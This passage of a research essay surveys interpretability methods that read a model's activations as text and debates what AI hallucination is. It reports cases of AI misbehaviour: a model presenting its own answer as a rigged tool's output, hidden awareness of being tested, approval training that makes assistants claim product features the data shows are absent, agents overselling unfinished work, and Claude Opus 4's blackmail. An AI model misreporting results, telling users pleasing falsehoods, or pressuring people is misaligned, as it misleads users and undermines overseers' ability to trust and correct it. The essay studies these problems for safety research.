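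In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as though the tool had returned it. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it registered the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. A separate method of tracing the calculation confirmed that the model had worked out the answer in advance.

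Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The explanations showed such suspicions in 16 percent of runs on a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced any, and on 26 percent of problems in a standard programming benchmark. The counting rule was generous, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if a single explanation qualified. A false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent per token would therefore flag 18 percent of transcripts. But the same method flagged less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations with users, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

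In a harder test, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor identified the motive in less than 3 percent of attempts without the explanations and in 12 to 15 percent when it could read them, but it still failed most of the time.

The verbaliser is also a language model, and it hallucinates. When explaining activations from a poem about a rabbit, it quoted a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims which recurred over several tokens were more often true. They could check only claims about the model's input text. Nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning, so these patterns may not hold for claims about it.

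*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to the training objective itself, because an explanation can help the reconstructor find the right activation while wrongly describing what that activation does. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" may lead a listener at a party to the right man even though his glass contains water. The paper compares such explanations to written reasoning that accompanies a process without reporting it, and to human explanations that psychologists have shown to be wrong. Steering experiments partly answer the objection, but only for the explanations that researchers have tested that way.

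It is also unclear how training affects the false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour while unsupported details increased. Chen's alternative trains the verbaliser on the range of activations compatible with an explanation instead of a single one, which curbed the growth in unsupported details in three families of open models. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first recover the text behind an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about it. This improved recovery of the gist by up to 17.1 percentage points and of details by up to 9.3. It also gives researchers an intermediate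 text to inspect, though it is easier to recover the text a model was given than to learn how the model interpreted it.

Developers have reason to keep trying, because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable of this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on translations of internal activity into text, but as of December 2026 its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

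## Is hallucination a drive, a guess or a mistake?

A model's own explanation of why it invented a court case is poor evidence, and the tools for reading its activations are still unreliable. Most people who argue about what hallucination is have therefore compared it with things humans do, such as adopting a lawyer's manner, bluffing in an exam, making an honest mistake or bullshitting. Each comparison suggests a different remedy and different expectations about future models.

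### What each reading claims

In *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat an invented legal precedent as a sign of the gap between what AIs try to do, such as sounding like a confident lawyer, and what users want, such as a brief they can use. In a footnote, they claim only that training on text left the model with a disposition, although "try" may suggest a goal. If they are right, whether a model invents something should depend on the conventions of what it is writing. It would make up cases in a brief but admit ignorance in a letter from a historian who has lost the records.

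Their other suggestion, that the model plays a lawyer who knows the precedents, is close to the persona selection model. It implies that the model should answer the same question differently when it plays a different character.

Alexander's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, from March 2026, compares hallucinations to students' guesses on tests. At school, he filled in C when he couldn't answer a multiple-choice question. But he never wrote "John Smith" when asked who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona, although a one in 10,000 chance of being right is better than none. He also imagines a student writing an essay in which Thomas Edison invents the cotton gin in 1910 and a made-up historian confirms it. Nearly every student would be too embarrassed to do this. A model feels no embarrassment and, in Alexander's account, its training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong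 ones, so it writes the essay. He dislikes the word "hallucination" because it makes the behaviour look like proof that the machine is mindless, when most people have done a milder version of the same thing.

Kalai and colleagues also compare models to students, but only to explain why guessing survives post-training. They treat the false statements as ordinary statistical errors that begin in pretraining. People learn to admit uncertainty outside school, where making up a birthday leads to embarrassment, but developers keep scoring models with exams. Exams also favour a precise bluff, such as "September 30", over a vaguer answer like "sometime in autumn".

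Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. They reason that ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or intends to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it. Either way, they conclude, its true answers are as much bullshit as its false ones. They are confident only that this is "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead anyone about what the speaker is doing.

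### Can indifference to truth be measured?

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that an actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, and nobody calls that bullshitting. In his view, bullshit needs an ulterior motive, which chatbots lack. He also denies that chatbots are indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. A reader of the article objected that a compass becomes erratic near the pole, but that arguably improves the comparison, because a text predictor also fails where text is a poor guide to the facts, as with a birthday that nobody wrote down.

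*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), a Routledge journal article on the dispute, adds that the charge has implausible implications. The charge also has a practical weakness, because if the label covers everything a model writes, it can't explain why some answers are false and others true.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made the idea more precise. They put each statement to the model as a multiple-choice question, treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, and compared this with what it told users. Their Bullshit Index is

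$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|$$

where p is the model's belief in each statement, y is 1 if it claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false, and r is the correlation between the two. If the claims follow the beliefs, the index is close to 0. A consistent liar also scores close to 0, since its claims are the reverse of its beliefs. A score close to 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

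By this measure, a bluffing student doesn't count as a bullshitter. Suppose a model gives four possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then asserts the first and denies the others. The answer it asserts is probably wrong, and the model states it too confidently, but its claims still follow its beliefs. The correlation between them is 0.77, so the index is only 0.23.

Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models as shopping assistants. The user wants a feature, such as 5G, and the assistant has information about the cheapest product. Depending on the version, this information lists the feature as present, lists it as absent, or omits it. The researchers compared the models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

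| Feature, in the assistant's information | Before this training | After this training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not given | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row looks like hallucination, because the model fills a gap with something the user would like to hear. The last row can't be guessing, because the assistant had the correct answer in its prompt. Liang and colleagues found that the model's beliefs had become disconnected from its claims more than they had become confused, and the index rose by 0.285.

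Training for approval can evidently produce something close to what the Glasgow philosophers described. But before that training, the same model's claims followed its information fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with the view that text predictors are indifferent to truth by nature. It is also unclear how much of a commercial assistant's hallucination is of this kind, because the models studied were small and were rewarded only for satisfaction, whereas commercial developers also reward accuracy. The index also can't distinguish an assistant that has learned to please shoppers from one that is stuck on one word, since either would score 1 by saying "yes" to everything.

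### Four observations

Four facts about hallucination might help to decide between the readings. A model's answers to the same question often vary between attempts. Models often give false answers even when told to answer only if they know. Hallucination rates fall when training penalises errors, and some false answers come with a signal inside the model that it doesn't know. The table shows what we would expect under each reading. The entries are inferences, and people who hold these views might dispute some of them.

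| Reading | Asking again | "Only if you know" | Penalty for errors | Internal signal of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's manner | New details, same style | Fails where the genre expects an answer | Helps if it changes the manner | Possible |
| A character who knows | New details, same character | Fails while the character knows | Helps if it changes the character | Possible, but outside the role |
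| A shameless guess | The same best guess | Should work if it changes the scoring | Helps | Expected |
| A statistical error | Answers vary with the model's probabilities | Depends on later training | Helps where the model can tell what it knows | Not required |
| Bullshit | Anything plausible | Fails | Helps only if truth starts to pay | Possible, but ignored |

The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai are a small problem for Alexander's account, because a student who wants marks should give the most likely answer every time. If three dates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, always naming the first earns 0.5 points on average, while naming each date in proportion to its probability earns 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. But pretraining favours giving answers in proportion to their probabilities, as it did with the volume numbers of invented cases.

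Pretraining also penalizes wrong guesses somewhat, because any probability the model gives to a wrong token is probability it can't give to the right one. Kalai and colleagues' account therefore explains the varying answers better. Alexander's account still works for a complete stranger's birthday, where all 365 dates are equally likely and there is no best guess to repeat. His account also fits later training better, since binary grading should push a model towards repeating its most likely answer, whether or not it is right.

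DeepSeek-V3 gave those dates even though the prompt asked for an answer only "if you know". A student who understood that instruction would have left a blank. The character view can explain this, since a character who knows the date would give it. Or training may have graded the model the same way whatever the prompt asked for, so it learned to ignore such wording. But instructions do work on some models, such as GPT-5-mini, which stopped declining questions when Kalai's team told it to guess.

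When completing a bare sentence, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a sport for Michael Batkin, an unknown person, but it did not do so when answering as an assistant. This is some support for the character view, but the chat format also seems to switch on a habit of refusing, which would have the same effect.

All five readings are consistent with the effect of penalties, because training can change a manner or a character as well as a guessing habit. The size of the effect is more informative. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with a small Llama model, penalising errors removed far more wrong answers than right ones, so the model must have had some way to tell its worse answers from its better ones. Many of the wrong answers it gave under binary grading were therefore guesses it could have avoided, and describing them only as errors leaves this out.

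The evidence from inside models is mixed. Many models have an internal signal that marks a name as unknown. A model that makes up a fact despite this signal is guessing, or bullshitting if the signal doesn't affect what it claims. Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy was closer to an honest mistake, because his familiar name seems to have switched the signal off.

The readings are more compatible than they seem. Kalai and colleagues explain how a model comes to assign probability to a false date, and Alexander explains why it gives a date at all. The same birthday can start as a statistical error and reach the user as a guess. If a model fills gaps like this across many topics and wordings, the habit is also a drive in the behavioural sense. But none of the four observations requires the model to have an aim, such as wanting to sound like a lawyer.

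### A wrong objective, or a departure from it?

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a stronger claim about AI, often summed up as "you don't get what you train for". The phrase can mean that designers reward something other than what they want, or that the trained model pursues something other than what they rewarded.

Hallucination is strong evidence that designers reward the wrong thing. Users want a true answer or an admission of ignorance, but the prediction loss rewards plausible text and binary grading rewards guesses. If guessing earned the best score, a model that guesses is doing what its training selected for.

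Bayes' rule shows why hallucination alone can't establish that a model has departed from its objective. Suppose the objective rewards guessing, and a model whose tendencies match it is certain to guess. A model whose tendencies have departed from it in some unknown direction might still guess, say with a probability of 0.7. If the two cases are equally likely at first, seeing the model guess lowers the probability of a departure from 50 to 41 percent. The 0.7 is invented, but no other value would make guessing evidence for a departure, since a probability can't be higher than 1.

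Alexander also blames the reward. He writes that nobody has worked out how to align it with what people want. But he thinks AIs are "smart enough to understand the game they're actually playing", which goes beyond the evidence. Training can strengthen a guessing habit in a model that has no representation of the exam, just as it taught the CoinRun agents to run right without teaching them what earned the points.

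Yudkowsky and Soares's discussion of the legal brief is compatible with this, since it contrasts the AI's behaviour with what users want, not with the training objective. They argue elsewhere in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training can give an AI preferences that differ from the objective. In their example, an AI that has learned to paint a barn red might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Any of these would get the barn painted, but each would lead to different behaviour in other situations.

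Their main evidence for this comes from human evolution. They add an informal online poll, which they advise readers not to take too seriously. About 49 percent of more than 1,500 respondents declined to pay a dollar for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes. Evolution "rewarded" passing on genes, yet these people turned down a chance to do so on a huge scale. People who invent a citation to pass an exam haven't turned down anything comparable.

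We can't tell which preferences a model has from its hallucinations alone. A model that pursues high scores, one with a habit of completing patterns and one that prefers to sound knowledgeable could all invent the same legal precedent. To tell them apart, we need a situation in which they would act differently. Langosco and colleagues created such a test for a game-playing agent by moving the coin, which had always been at the end of the level during training.

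Some hallucinations could be evidence of a tendency that the training objective doesn't reward. Suppose developers give a point for every right answer and deduct one for every wrong answer, and after long training a model still answers questions on which it estimates its chance of being right at 20 percent. Each answer has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, while "I don't know" would score zero. A model that Wei and colleagues trained with this penalty still got about a fifth of questions wrong, but it may have overestimated its chances or needed more training.

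GPT-5 provides somewhat better evidence. Training it on impossible tasks helped much less with unfamiliar kinds of unanswerable question, so it seems to have learned a narrower lesson than OpenAI intended. But other parts of its training may still have rewarded guessing, so conflicting rewards could also explain the limited improvement.

If hallucination comes from a wrong objective, developers can correct the scoring and expect the behaviour to change. If training has instead given the model a different goal, better scoring may teach it to behave well only in situations like the ones being scored. On short factual questions, hallucination has mostly changed with the scoring.

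### From invented cases to more capable systems

Yudkowsky and Soares expect differences that look small today to have "huge consequences if the AIs got smarter". They think of an AI's present behaviour as a balance among many internal tendencies that depends on its intelligence and inputs. A more capable AI has more options and more control over its inputs, so the balance could shift, much as people now eat very differently from their ancestors. Odd behaviour that is rare today could become typical.

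This argument would hold even if hallucination were fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a fix would be lucrative, that many people are looking for one, and that more reliable AIs will arrive eventually, whether through a small change to language models or a new design. They think a fix might even push AIs past a dangerous threshold, because an unreliable AI can't carry out the long chains of reasoning needed to build a moon rocket.

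Hallucination is an awkward example for their forecast, though, because a more capable model tends to make fewer false claims. A model that imitates a lawyer and knows the case law will cite real cases, because that is the closest imitation of a real brief. The errors that remain may do more harm if they are harder to spot. Suppose an older model makes 30 false claims in a hundred and readers catch 20 of them, while a newer one makes 15 and readers catch 3. The number of false claims has halved, but the number readers miss has risen from 10 to 12. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, reports a similar impression of AI agents. He thinks their ability to make their work look good is improving faster than their ability to do it well, especially where the work is hard to check.

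The natural reply is that developers fix faults that are visible, harmful and easy to measure, and hallucination is all three. For example, the best models now rarely invent references. In mid-2025 Yudkowsky and Soares drew a lesson from the fact that training for user satisfaction had made AIs flatter people while they continued to hallucinate. That lesson now looks weaker for hallucination than for flattery, because some developers have sharply reduced hallucination on some tests.

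*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* makes a more general case for optimism. According to the classic account, training hard on imperfect measures should produce AIs that value things people don't. The essay argues that developers have trained AIs harder and harder in this way, and that the resulting AIs are "really nice and somewhat naive". Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect AIs to behave nicely in ordinary use, whatever their underlying drives. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they point instead to extreme situations, such as those in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. Optimists also need to explain Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in July 2026.

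Alexander also rejects the plan to solve problems as they arise. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* is a fable about a man who wants to escape the demons holding him captive. When he mentions a troubling thought, a scholar beats him with a club and announces that the man no longer wants any such thing, so there is no problem, though presumably the man has just learned to keep such thoughts to himself.

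The fable fits some faults much better than others. The scholar finds out what Nicholas wants only because Nicholas tells him. A tester can look up a birthday without the model's cooperation, so the model can't hide a wrong date the way Nicholas can hide a wish. Factual questions with known answers are therefore close to the best case for fixing problems as they arise. When an AI summarises research that experts disagree about, there is no answer key, and training may reward a summary that merely convinces the grader.

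In April 2026 Greenblatt gave a 45 percent chance that overselling and unfinished work would be virtually gone within a year on tasks like his own, but he thought they were very likely to persist where work is extremely hard to check. His countermeasures, which included separate AI reviewers, solved about 80 percent of one aspect of the problem and about 50 percent of another. The reviewers' judgement seemed to get somewhat worse when the AI doing the work used their reviews to decide what to do next.

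He thinks much depends on how companies fix the problem. If they collect better grades for commercially valuable tasks that are easy to check, the improvement may not carry over to safety research, where good work is hard to tell from bad. Methods that improve how models generalise would help more widely.

Repairs could make things worse. Companies keep the training methods whose models behave well in use. If those methods still reward cheating during training, they will favour models that cheat in training and behave well elsewhere. A model that hides ulterior goals would behave this way, although Greenblatt notes that other kinds of model would too.

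The fall in hallucination is therefore encouraging mainly for other faults that testers can check against a known answer, and much less so for faults that appear only in unfamiliar situations or that nobody yet knows how to grade.
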